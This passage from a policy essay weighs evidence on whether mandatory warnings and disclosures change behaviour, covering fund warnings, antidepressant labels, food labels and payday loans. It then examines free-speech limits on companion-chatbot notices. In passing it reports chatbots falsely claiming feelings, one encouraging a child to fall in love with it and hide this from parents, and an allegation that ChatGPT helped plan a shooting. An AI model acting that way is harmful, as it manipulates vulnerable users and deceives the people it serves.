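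Before starting, some participants saw no warning and others saw the standard one. In two of the experiments, a third group read that although other investors may go by past returns, "funds with low fees have the highest future results". The table shows how often each group chose the cheaper fund.

| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Line naming low fees |
|---|---|---|---|
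| Experienced investors, funds that track an index | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| People who had never invested, funds that track an index | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning made no significant difference in any of the experiments. People had to click to confirm that they had read it, and it stayed on the screen throughout, so they can't have missed it. Experienced investors with little financial knowledge even chose the more expensive fund more often when they saw the warning. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the warning discouraged these people from relying on past returns without giving them another guide, so some may have treated a high price as a sign of quality.

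The line about low fees helped both groups that saw it, and the benefit was about twice as large for people who had never invested as for experienced investors. But the line both named a better choice and compared the reader with other investors. Newall and Parker had already separated these two elements in a test in which 1,003 people each chose once between four funds. With the standard warning, 12.3% chose the cheapest fund. A plain statement that fees matter most raised this to 17.9%, and a line that also mentioned other investors raised it to 20.7%. Naming the better choice therefore probably accounts for much of the benefit, but not all of it.

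Newall and Parker's test also shows how little even a good disclaimer can do against a tempting product. They gave the cheapest fund the worst past returns, 2% a year against 8% for the most expensive. Nearly four-fifths of the people who read the best disclaimer didn't pick the cheapest fund, and 28.4% picked the most expensive. In the 60-choice experiments, the cheaper fund did better about half the time, so the advice was much easier to follow. A companion chatbot is more like the fund with the 8% return, because it is attentive in every conversation and the notice has to counteract that each time.

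Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from the disclaimers that governments require in advertisements. They argue that telling people to change or avoid a behaviour often has the opposite effect. The supplement disclaimer and the standard fund warning fit this conclusion. Researchers wrote the disclaimers that helped investors, so these show that a disclaimer can work, but not that governments have been choosing good ones. Some compulsory numerical labels have also worked better than sentences.

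A notice on a chatbot could name a better choice where one exists. A system that answers questions about medicines might tell people to check any dose with a pharmacist, which is more useful than telling them it is an AI. But the advice would have to be right for nearly everyone who reads it. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues warn that their line was true only because both funds held the same investments, and that low fees are not always a good guide when funds invest in different things.

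### The warning on antidepressants

Investors and supplement buyers mostly carried on as before, but the American warning on antidepressants may have changed behaviour in a way the FDA didn't intend. Trials had found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children and adolescents taking the drugs than among those taking a placebo. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA warned about this in October 2003. In January 2005 it required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on labels and in advertisements, and in May 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24. The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely.

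Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, looked for studies of outcomes after the warnings and found 34, of which 11 met their criteria for research design. Howell reports in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* that the review found the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide. Stephen Soumerai has urged the FDA to move the boxed warnings into the list of routine warnings, or perhaps remove them (Patient Care, 2024).

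The trials tested what the drugs do, while studies of the warning mostly follow whole populations over time. Researchers can check whether the figures after a warning depart from the earlier trend. This method captures deaths, which are too rare for most trials to measure, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same years. Soumerai argues that the harms are too consistent across studies to be a coincidence. However, studies of the same country in the same years are affected by the same other changes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

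Soumerai also points to the lack of observed benefits. But HMP Global Learning Network reports that the review found only one study of whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and the reviewers call for caution on that point. About twenty years after the first warning, there was almost no evidence on whether it had achieved its purpose. States that are about to require reminders on companion chatbots could easily repeat this mistake unless someone plans how to measure the effect before the laws start.

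Other researchers defend the warning. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) concludes that the trial evidence justifies the warning and criticises the research that blames it for suicides. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argues that opponents of the warning cited population studies misleadingly. Both papers came out before the 2024 review, which excluded most of the studies it found because they didn't meet its standards, so neither paper answers the review's strongest evidence.

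Both sides could be partly right. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicides among younger people. If that is correct, the warning could be accurate about suicidal thoughts and behaviour and still lead to deaths by putting people off treatment. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two patients with major depression who refused medication, possibly raising their own risk. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they illustrate how an accurate warning about one option can lead someone to choose another that is also dangerous.

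A warning's message can also spread beyond its intended audience or change as people repeat it. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese study, notes that similar warnings elsewhere also affected prescriptions for groups they didn't target. Dawson and Pies report that the US Secretary of Health and Human Services told Congress that the boxed warning on SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, covers homicidal behaviour, which it does not.

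In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated information for people taking antidepressants, after a review that involved patients, families and independent experts. The measures include a card about suicidal behaviour, which pharmacies could stock before it becomes more widely available in medicine packs (Marshall, 2026). It is too early to know whether the card will lead patients to watch for symptoms or to stop taking their medicine.

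The antidepressant dispute lends some support to the fear that reminders on companion chatbots could backfire, although a chatbot is not a medical treatment and the reminders are much milder. If a reminder persuaded a lonely person to close the app, the result would depend on what they did next. In the trial with first-year students, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and chatting with an AI friend didn't, so a reminder could suggest texting someone, much as the best fund warning mentioned low fees. Nobody seems to have tested such a reminder. It might help a user who has drifted away from friends, but the researchers assigned each student a partner, and someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else would have no one to text.

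## Food, drug and credit disclosures that changed behaviour

The mandatory disclosures with the best record mostly give people a number. Unlike the supplement disclaimer, a calorie count varies between products, so people can use it to choose. A manufacturer that has to print an unflattering number may also change the recipe.

### Shoppers and manufacturers

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and raised vegetable intake by 13.5%, though the vegetable figure comes from only five studies. The labels did not significantly change intake of sodium, saturated fat, fruit or whole grains, according to the World Obesity Federation.

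In the studies that measured what was in the food, labelling cut sodium by 8.9% and artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64.3%. These changes reach everyone who buys the products, including people who never read a label. Manufacturers probably cut trans fat more than sodium because they could switch to other fats without most customers noticing, whereas salt is a large part of how food tastes.

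The 64.3% figure for trans fat comes from three studies, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 37.5% to 91.1%. Labels were introduced while health campaigns and, in some places, legal limits were also pushing companies to cut trans fat. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical study that isolated the effect of trans-fat labels, so the 64.3% probably includes some of the effect of the campaigns and limits.

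*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review of 39 articles, suggests that compulsory labels change recipes more than voluntary ones. Shangguan and colleagues found no such difference, but with only three studies of trans fat and four of sodium, they were unlikely to detect one.

The effect on shoppers looks smaller in the most careful review of calorie labels. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. With labels, people would choose about 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal, a cut of 1.8%, which the reviewers rate as high-certainty evidence. They also estimate that people ate 5.9% less, but that figure comes from short laboratory studies and they have little confidence in it.

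Even a 1.8% reduction could matter if it lasted. Clarke and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra 24 calories a day would account for the 9 kg that some English adults gained between 1999 and 2009. Cutting 11 calories from each of three meals would save 33 a day. But none of the randomised studies of food choice lasted longer than 13 weeks, and the review did not cover how companies responded.

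The estimated effect was about six times as large in laboratories as in restaurants and shops, although the difference was not statistically significant. Almost everything known about notices on chatbots comes from online experiments, where people are paid to look at the screen, so the notices' effects could also be smaller among ordinary users.

Labels that interpret a number for shoppers seem to change choices more than the number alone. Song and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, found that traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and that warnings about particular nutrients multiplied them by 3.6. If 20% of shoppers would otherwise choose the healthier product, about 27% would do so with traffic lights and 47% with the warnings. Unlike the disclaimers that failed, these warnings go only on products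 high in something unhealthy, so a shopper who sees one can look for a product without a warning. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, assumes that it stays constant, for lack of evidence.

### Labels on genetically engineered food

From July 2016, Vermont required packaged food with genetically engineered ingredients to carry a phrase such as "produced using genetic engineering", with no figure. Opponents had warned that the label would make people think the food was dangerous, but the result surprised people on both sides of the argument. A federal law overrode Vermont's within weeks, though the labels stayed on many packs for months.

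Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country, covering 7,871 people, and report that the labels reduced opposition to genetically engineered food by 19%. The table gives the average answers on scales from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean more opposition in the Vermont surveys and more concern in the surveys elsewhere.

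| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after the labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after the labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

A before-and-after comparison that allows for the change elsewhere gives a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7%. The 19% comes from a model that also allows for each place's earlier trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising, so the model in effect compares the later surveys with the level opposition would have reached if it had kept rising. But by March 2017 both averages were almost exactly where they had been three years earlier. The surveys are good evidence that the labels did not cause alarm, and weaker evidence that they reassured anyone.

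It is also unclear how the labels would have reassured people. The share of Vermonters who had sought or noticed information about genetic engineering did not change significantly after the labels appeared. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give people a sense of control. In Wallheimer's article for Purdue University, Lusk also suggests that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine. The surveys measured attitudes, not purchases, and in *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, labels didn't change what students chose to eat.

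If Lusk is right about trusted brands, an identity notice on a familiar app could make people more comfortable with AI companions. In Vermont, greater comfort with genetically engineered food brought people closer to the view of most scientists, who think it is safe to eat. Scientists have not reached similar agreement that companion chatbots are safe, so reassuring people about them might be a mistake.

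### The drug facts box

American drug advertisements have to list side effects, but most don't quantify the benefit. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes an advertisement with the claim that the cholesterol drug Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The drug lowered the four-year risk from 2.8% to 1.5%. Both descriptions are accurate, but patients need the second to judge whether the drug is worth taking.

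Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch designed a one-page table to replace the small print. It shows what happened in the trials to people who took the drug and people who didn't, with benefits and side effects together. The table for Abilify, when added to an antidepressant, shows that an extra 11% of patients improved substantially and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness.

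In 2009 they published two randomised trials, summarised in Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. The drugs had invented names but real data. Some people also saw the boxes, and the others got the standard list of risks. With the boxes, 70% knew that the better drug was a lot more effective, against 8% without them. When asked to choose a drug, 68% of those who saw the boxes picked the better one, against 31% of the others.

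The second trial concerned drugs to prevent heart disease. Among participants given a box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without one. Of those without a box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These are very large effects for a disclosure, but the effect on behaviour can be much smaller than the effect on belief. The heartburn boxes produced a gap of 62 percentage points in knowledge but 37 in choice. The choice was also hypothetical, because the drugs had invented names. The researchers were testing their own design, which they later tried to spread through a company they founded.

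Sentences can also work if they explain how to use the figures. In a later trial with 2,944 people, some boxes came with brief explanations warning about new drugs and about drugs that improve a laboratory measurement without any proven effect on health. With the explanations, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without them. The share who chose an older drug over an equally effective new one was 53% with the explanations and 34% without.

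Regulators have been slow to act on this evidence. An FDA advisory committee supported the boxes unanimously, but by 2013 the agency wanted another three to five years to study them. The guides that American pharmacies hand out with many drugs still concentrate on harms and omit how likely the drug is to help, according to Wang, Davis, Woloshin and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

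### Payday loans and credit cards

The payday experiment comes closest to measuring what people do with their own money. A payday loan is a small loan with a flat fee, due on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers can't repay on time and pay the fee again to renew the loan. At $15 per $100, a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks, which may seem tolerable. Over three months of renewals it costs about $270, while the same debt on a credit card at 20% interest would cost about $15.

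For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (2009), Bertrand and Morse ran a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. They printed short disclosures on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash, according to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013). One version added up the fees in dollars over time and compared them with those for other kinds of credit. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third described how long borrowers typically take to repay.

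J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* reports that people who got the dollar version borrowed $55 (23%) less than the comparison group in each later pay cycle. The interest-rate version reduced borrowing by 16% and the repayment version by 12%. For the dollar version, the published paper's abstract in the AEA RCT Registry reports an 11% fall over four months in how many people took out further loans, rather than in how much they borrowed.

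The dollar version probably worked best because it showed borrowers a cost they weren't calculating themselves. Lenders must already state an annual interest rate, but few people can convert a rate of several hundred per cent into the cost of a loan they expect to repay in two weeks. The main limitation, as Credit Slips points out, is that the lenders' behaviour stayed the same. If a law required the envelope, a clerk could tell customers to ignore it or hand over the cash without it.

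The American credit card law of 2009 both required a disclosure and limited fees, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) uses data on 160 million accounts to compare personal cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The fee limits cut the cost of borrowing by 1.6% of the average balance per year, and by more than 5.3% for people with poor credit scores. Banks did not make up the loss by raising interest charges or lending less. The researchers estimated that the limits saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year.

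The law also required each bill to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months, and the interest this would save. Slightly more people began paying exactly that amount, but there was no evidence of a change in total payments. The disclosure had almost no effect even though it gave cardholders a personal figure when they were deciding how much to pay. Many people who pay the minimum may be unable to pay more. The fee limits helped these people without requiring them to read or do anything.

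### Why these did better than disclaimers

The successful disclosures gave people information they didn't already have. In the heart-drug trial, most people who saw no box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold, so there was a large mistake to correct. In the British chatbot experiment, there was almost no mistake for the identity notice to correct, but the intent disclosure gave people new information and halved the chatbot's influence without using any numbers.

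The information also helped people choose between alternatives, which a disclaimer that every product carries cannot do. But a figure helps only if people know it matters. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2006), business students at Wharton and undergraduates at Harvard divided $10,000 between four funds that tracked the same share index, so the cheapest was the best choice. Over 95% of students given only the funds' prospectuses failed to put all their money in the cheapest one. A one-page comparison of fees moved money towards cheaper funds, but 85% of students who received it still failed to choose only the cheapest.

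The comparison sheet helped the business students more than the undergraduates. The business students ranked fees as the most important factor in their decision, but without the sheet they paid almost as much in fees as the undergraduates, who ranked fees eighth out of eleven. All the information on the sheet was already in the prospectuses, so putting it on one page gave the most help to people who were already looking for it.

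Timing probably matters for the same reason. A menu shows the calorie count while the customer is choosing, and a payday borrower has the envelope in hand when the money runs out and another loan becomes tempting. A fund prospectus also states the fee, but it is buried in pages of other material.

Disclosure can work by putting pressure on companies even when it fails in every other way. If a few customers, a newspaper or a competitor compares the disclosed figures, the manufacturer has a reason to improve the product for everybody. This requires a figure that the company can change and other people can compare. A notice that a chatbot is an AI gives the company nothing to improve, because the company can't change that fact.

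These conditions come from a handful of cases and are easier to see in hindsight. The credit card bill met the first three but barely worked, so meeting those three doesn't guarantee success.

### What a chatbot's label could state

The table adapts four of these disclosures to chatbots. All the figures in it are invented.

| Precedent | What the provider would publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
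| Trans fat on a food label | "In 1,000 standard test conversations, this chatbot claimed to have feelings in 40. The average for companion apps is 210." | Some users might prefer a high figure |
| Drug facts box | Loneliness after four weeks among people randomly assigned to use the app, beside the figure for people who were not | Needs a trial, which goes out of date when the model changes |
| Payday loan envelope | "You have spent 41 hours here in the past month", on opening the app | Users may think the time well spent |
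| Calories on a menu | The share of medical questions it answers wrongly, beside the share for pharmacists | Test questions may be easier than real ones |

A published rate of how often a chatbot claims to have feelings would need a careful definition. Suppose each message has an independent 1% chance of containing such a claim. A claim would then appear in about 10% of conversations with ten chatbot messages and 63% of conversations with a hundred. A company could make the same chatbot look harmless or alarming by choosing the length of the test conversations. Judging from the chat logs of people who came to harm, long conversations seem to be worse than this arithmetic implies, and claims seem especially common after a user expresses romantic interest. A fair test would have to include both situations.

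Disclosing how often a companion app says "I love you" might correct a belief that an identity notice does not. A user may take the words as a response to them in particular. Learning that the app says them in six out of ten test conversations, and a rival app in almost none, would suggest that they reflect how the company built the product. This would be news to many users, and it would be true on any theory of consciousness. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would change how users feel.

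The figure might also attract the wrong customers. Some people want a companion app that says it loves them, and a high rate would work as an advertisement to them, whereas everybody who compares index funds wants a lower fee. The rate would be more useful to parents choosing an app for a child, to app stores, and to journalists, who could compare companies as they compare the salt in ready meals.

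Companies' response would depend on whether claims of feeling are more like trans fat, which can be removed with little notice from consumers, or more like salt, which consumers miss. If users hardly notice when the claims disappear, an embarrassing figure could lead companies to remove most of them within a few months. But conversations in the chat logs went on considerably longer after the chatbot claimed sentience, which suggests that the claims keep people talking. Companies that profit from long use may therefore accept an embarrassing figure.

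A facts box based on a trial would address harm more directly than a rate of claims, because it would show what happened to users. Researchers already have most of what such a box would contain for the AI friend called Sam, which their trial compared with keeping a journal and with texting a fellow student. A box with those three results would let people compare the options and see that texting was the better choice. Few companies would run such a trial voluntarily, and an unfavourable result might not hold for people unlike the students.

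The running total of hours would be the cheapest of the four to produce, because the company already has the data. China's rules include a similar measure, a reminder of time spent after every two hours of continuous use. But someone who uses an app for eighty minutes every day would never see that reminder, though they would spend 41 hours on the app in a month, about a full working week. Like the payday borrower, they may never have added it up.

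## Free-speech limits on these rules

A law requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots say "I love you" would compel speech, and a law banning chatbots from saying it would restrict speech. In the United States, a company could challenge either law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government. Judges apply different tests to different kinds of speech, and the outcome often depends on which test they use.

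| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required statements of uncontroversial fact about what a company sells | The statement reasonably relates to a real problem and isn't unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a sale | The limit directly advances a substantial aim and fits it reasonably well |
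| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that single out speech for its content | The law serves a compelling aim by the least restrictive means |

### Limits on what sellers claim

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court considered New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. It set out four questions:

1. Does the speech concern something lawful, and is it free of deception? If not, the government may ban it.
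2. Does the government have a substantial aim?
3. Does the limit directly advance that aim?
4. Is the limit no broader than the aim requires? Since 1989, a reasonable fit has been enough.

New York's ban failed on the fourth question. It helped save energy, but it also stopped the electricity company from promoting efficient devices such as heat pumps.

Behavioural evidence matters most for the third question. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), Florida defended a ban on accountants approaching potential clients in person, but had no studies of the harm it feared. The Court struck down the ban, holding that a government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "to a material degree". Two years later, the Florida Bar defended a 30-day ban on lawyers writing to accident victims. It had surveys in which the public objected to such letters, and it won five to four. The evidence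 doesn't have to come from a randomised trial, but a state with no evidence will probably lose.

A court may also strike down a rule because of its exceptions. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, which was meant to stop brewers from competing on strength. The government allowed this information on wine and spirits, so the Court did not believe the ban could achieve its aim.

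A rule can therefore be worth having and still be struck down. The hypothetical law in the first section prevented 2.4% of serious harms at very little cost, but a judge might not call 2.4% a material degree. A state has an easier case if it can prove that the words mislead buyers, as California's DMV found "Autopilot" did. The court can then uphold the rule on the first question, and the state doesn't have to show that banning the word prevents any crashes.

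### Statements that companies must make

The test for required statements comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add this, reasoning that a seller has little interest in withholding accurate facts about the service. Under this test, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Ohio did not need a survey to show that the promise could mislead people, because the Court thought this was obvious.

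In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California lost a challenge to two notices it required from pregnancy counselling centres, many of which opposed abortion. One required licensed clinics to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* didn't apply to this notice because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

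The other notice had neither problem, because centres without a medical licence only had to disclose that fact about their own services. The Court still rejected the requirement, because California had no evidence that women didn't already know the centres were unlicensed. It also thought the burden was excessive, since a centre might have to print the notice on its advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

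Required health warnings have a mixed record. In 2011 the FDA ordered cigarette makers to print nine graphic images on packs to reduce smoking. The FDA estimated that the images would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, an effect it could not distinguish statistically from zero. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied *Central Hudson* and rejected the images because it found no evidence that they would directly advance the FDA's aim.

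The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven new images, this time saying it aimed to improve public understanding of the risks. Another appeals court upheld these images under *Zauderer* in 2024, although a district judge blocked them in 2025 on the separate ground that the FDA had exceeded its powers under the tobacco statute. The FDA's more modest aim made the warnings easier to defend. A state could similarly defend an identity notice by claiming only that it informs users, not that it makes them less lonely. Its lawyers would then have no reason to find out whether the notice reduces harm.

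In the same month that it upheld the new cigarette images, the court rejected a Texas rule requiring pornography sites to display warnings that pornography is, for example, "potentially biologically addictive". The judges thought these claims too contentious for *Zauderer*. The difference seems to be that scientists agree about the dangers of smoking.

Disputes over social media warnings raise the same issue. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warnings for minors in 2025. The state's appeal was pending when NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked another court to block Minnesota's warnings (NetChoice, 2026). NetChoice has also sued New York over warnings about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*), arguing that the state would make websites display what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls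 "state-scripted" warnings. California faces a similar suit (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*).

These cases threaten some chatbot rules more than others. California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots are AI and that they may not be suitable for some minors. The suitability statement is a judgement about risk, so it is closer to the social media warnings and more open to challenge than the AI disclosure.

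A requirement to publish measurements, such as how often a chatbot claims to have feelings, would fall somewhere in between. The closest current dispute is over a California law, AB 2013, that makes AI developers describe their training data. According to LawAI, a judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI continues, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed.

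### Why judges prefer disclaimers to bans

American judges often ask whether a disclaimer could have achieved the same goal as a ban. The leading example is *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), in which the FDA had refused to allow four health claims for supplements, including one that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of some cancers. The appeals court held that the claims were at most potentially misleading, and told the FDA to consider allowing them with disclaimers about the weakness of the evidence. The agency's system of grading claims from A to D grew out of this case.

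The court said the FDA could still ban claims if it proved that disclaimers would confuse people or fail to correct the deception, though the judges doubted it could prove this. But in the FDA's later experiment on food claims, people thought a food was more likely to prevent disease when the claim had a grade of C than when it had no grade, which is very close to the proof the judges had in mind. Research on failed disclaimers can therefore help a state defend a ban, but only if the disclaimers tested resemble those the company proposes.

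The dairy in *Ocheesee Creamery v. Putnam* (2017) sold skim milk with nothing added. Florida reserved the words "skim milk" for milk with its vitamin A replaced, and wanted the dairy to use another name. The appeals court held that a state can't make an accurate term misleading just by adopting its own definition of it. Florida could have required the label to disclose that the milk lacked vitamin A, which would have restricted less speech.

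Makers of plant-based food have won on similar grounds when their labels were clear. Tofurky, which makes plant-based meat, persuaded a federal judge to stop Arkansas from enforcing its ban on meat names against the company. In 2020 Miyoko's, a vegan dairy company, won the right to keep calling its product "vegan butter" in California while its case continued, because the state had little evidence of confusion. An appeals court let Louisiana keep its law, but only after accepting the state's argument that it applied solely to companies that intend to mislead. The evidence that few shoppers mistake a veggie burger for beef thus weakened these states' legal position as well as the practical case for their laws.

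### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of these cases concerned words that people or companies had chosen. A chatbot's replies are harder to classify, because nobody at the company writes them or reads them before the user does.

The main ruling came in a suit against Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She claimed that the app's human-like manner was a defect that had led him to read too much into its messages. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law.

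In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But WUFT (2025) reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". According to Legal Newsline, she thought the company had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech.

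*The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article, correctly points out that Conway only declined to decide, at an early stage, whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. News coverage sometimes made this sound like a ruling that it does not. Conway let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed. The case later settled without a definitive answer, as Lyons notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* (2026).

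Later cases have not settled the matter. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's scepticism with a Georgia state court's suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive speech. In the Georgia case, a radio host lost a defamation suit against OpenAI, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. In July 2026, however, a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit that may answer the question more directly. The plaintiff says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband.

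Defenders of First Amendment protection for AI output rely on two main arguments. One, from *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026), is that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The other is that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) fears that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI may tell people. Lyons concludes that many outputs deserve protection.

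On the other side, the America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* asks who is speaking when a chatbot encourages a child to fall in love with it and hide this from their parents. It notes that bookstores and libraries do nothing like that.

The digital-rights group EFF argues that it is a mistake to think of the chatbot as a speaker, because free speech should protect the human choices behind its output. This is an argument against anthropomorphism, and it may help states defend these rules. If a chatbot's "I have feelings" is really the company's statement, then it is a seller's claim about its product, and a state can forbid sellers from making false claims. Relying on users' right to receive information would not help the company much more, because users gain little from false information about the product.

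I would be surprised if judges denied chatbots all free-speech protection, since that would let a state ban one for criticising its governor. But that protection would not cover every sentence a chatbot produces.

### "This is an AI"

Requiring an identity notice is the easiest of these rules to defend. The notice is true and concerns the product itself, and New York lets companies choose the wording. The Supreme Court also spoke favorably of a similar requirement in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). It struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charity, but said a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals.

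The best argument against the AI notice comes from the ruling on unlicensed centres in *NIFLA*. California lost partly because it couldn't show that women didn't already know what its notice told them, and in the British experiment nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. New York and California also exempt customer-service bots, whose users are more likely to be mistaken. A challenger could compare these exemptions with the beer-label rules in *Coors*. FIRE objects more broadly to New York's chatbot measures, arguing that the First Amendment doesn't let the government regulate chatbot speech because it thinks the speech is misleading or harmful.

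California's rule for adults mostly avoids the *NIFLA* problem, because it applies only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. New York's opening notice would probably survive too, since one sentence a day is a tiny burden. Courts are more likely to strike down frequent reminders. In 2019 an appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule requiring warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, because the evidence suggested that warnings half that size would work. A company facing the GUARD Act's half-hourly notices could similarly argue that New York's three-hour interval is enough, and nobody has evidence that the shorter interval works better.

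Reminders might work by interrupting people, but *Zauderer* rests on the value of giving buyers information, and an interruption doesn't inform them. A state that relies on this effect would do better to defend the interruption as a design rule and drop the required words.

No court seems to have ruled on these notices yet, and waiting may weaken a challenge. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, finding that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The judge also held it against xAI that it took almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises. New York's AI companion law has been in force for over a year, so a challenge to it may face the same objection.

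### "This system has no feelings"

A rule requiring companies to say that their AI has no feelings is much harder to defend, because *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a company could argue that the state was making it take a side. A company that considered the question open would have to tell its customers something it did not believe.

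A state could defend a required denial of chatbot consciousness in two ways. It could argue that hardly any expert thinks current chatbots feel anything, and that a few dissenters don't make a fact controversial. It could also cite a 2019 appeals court ruling that upheld a required notice about mobile phone radiation. The court read *NIFLA* narrowly, treating a statement as controversial only if it forces a company to take sides in a heated political dispute. Machine consciousness is probably not such a dispute today. If the campaign for AI rights that Suleyman predicts gets going, it will become one, and a law requiring the denial might become unconstitutional.

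The wording suggested earlier would be safer. It says that there is no good evidence that AI has feelings and that experts disagree about how to find out whether it does. A statement about what the program does between conversations would be safer still, because a company can easily check it, just as a dairy can test its milk for vitamin A.

### Posing as a human or a therapist

No First Amendment test protects a chatbot's claim to be human when the claim is meant to deceive a customer into buying something. But the claim isn't deceptive when a user has asked the chatbot to play a detective who insists on being human, and the Supreme Court has refused to treat all falsehoods as unprotected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because the law applied whether or not the liar gained anything. Washington's ban on "claiming to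 be human" requires operators only to take reasonable measures, and a court could read it as covering answers to sincere questions but not fiction.

Professional titles have their own line of cases. In *Ibanez v. Florida* (1994), the state's accountancy board had reprimanded a lawyer for advertising that she was also a qualified accountant. The Supreme Court sided with her because the titles were true and the board had no evidence that they misled anyone. A chatbot that introduces itself as a licensed psychologist is making a false claim, so California's law against implying a licence looks secure.

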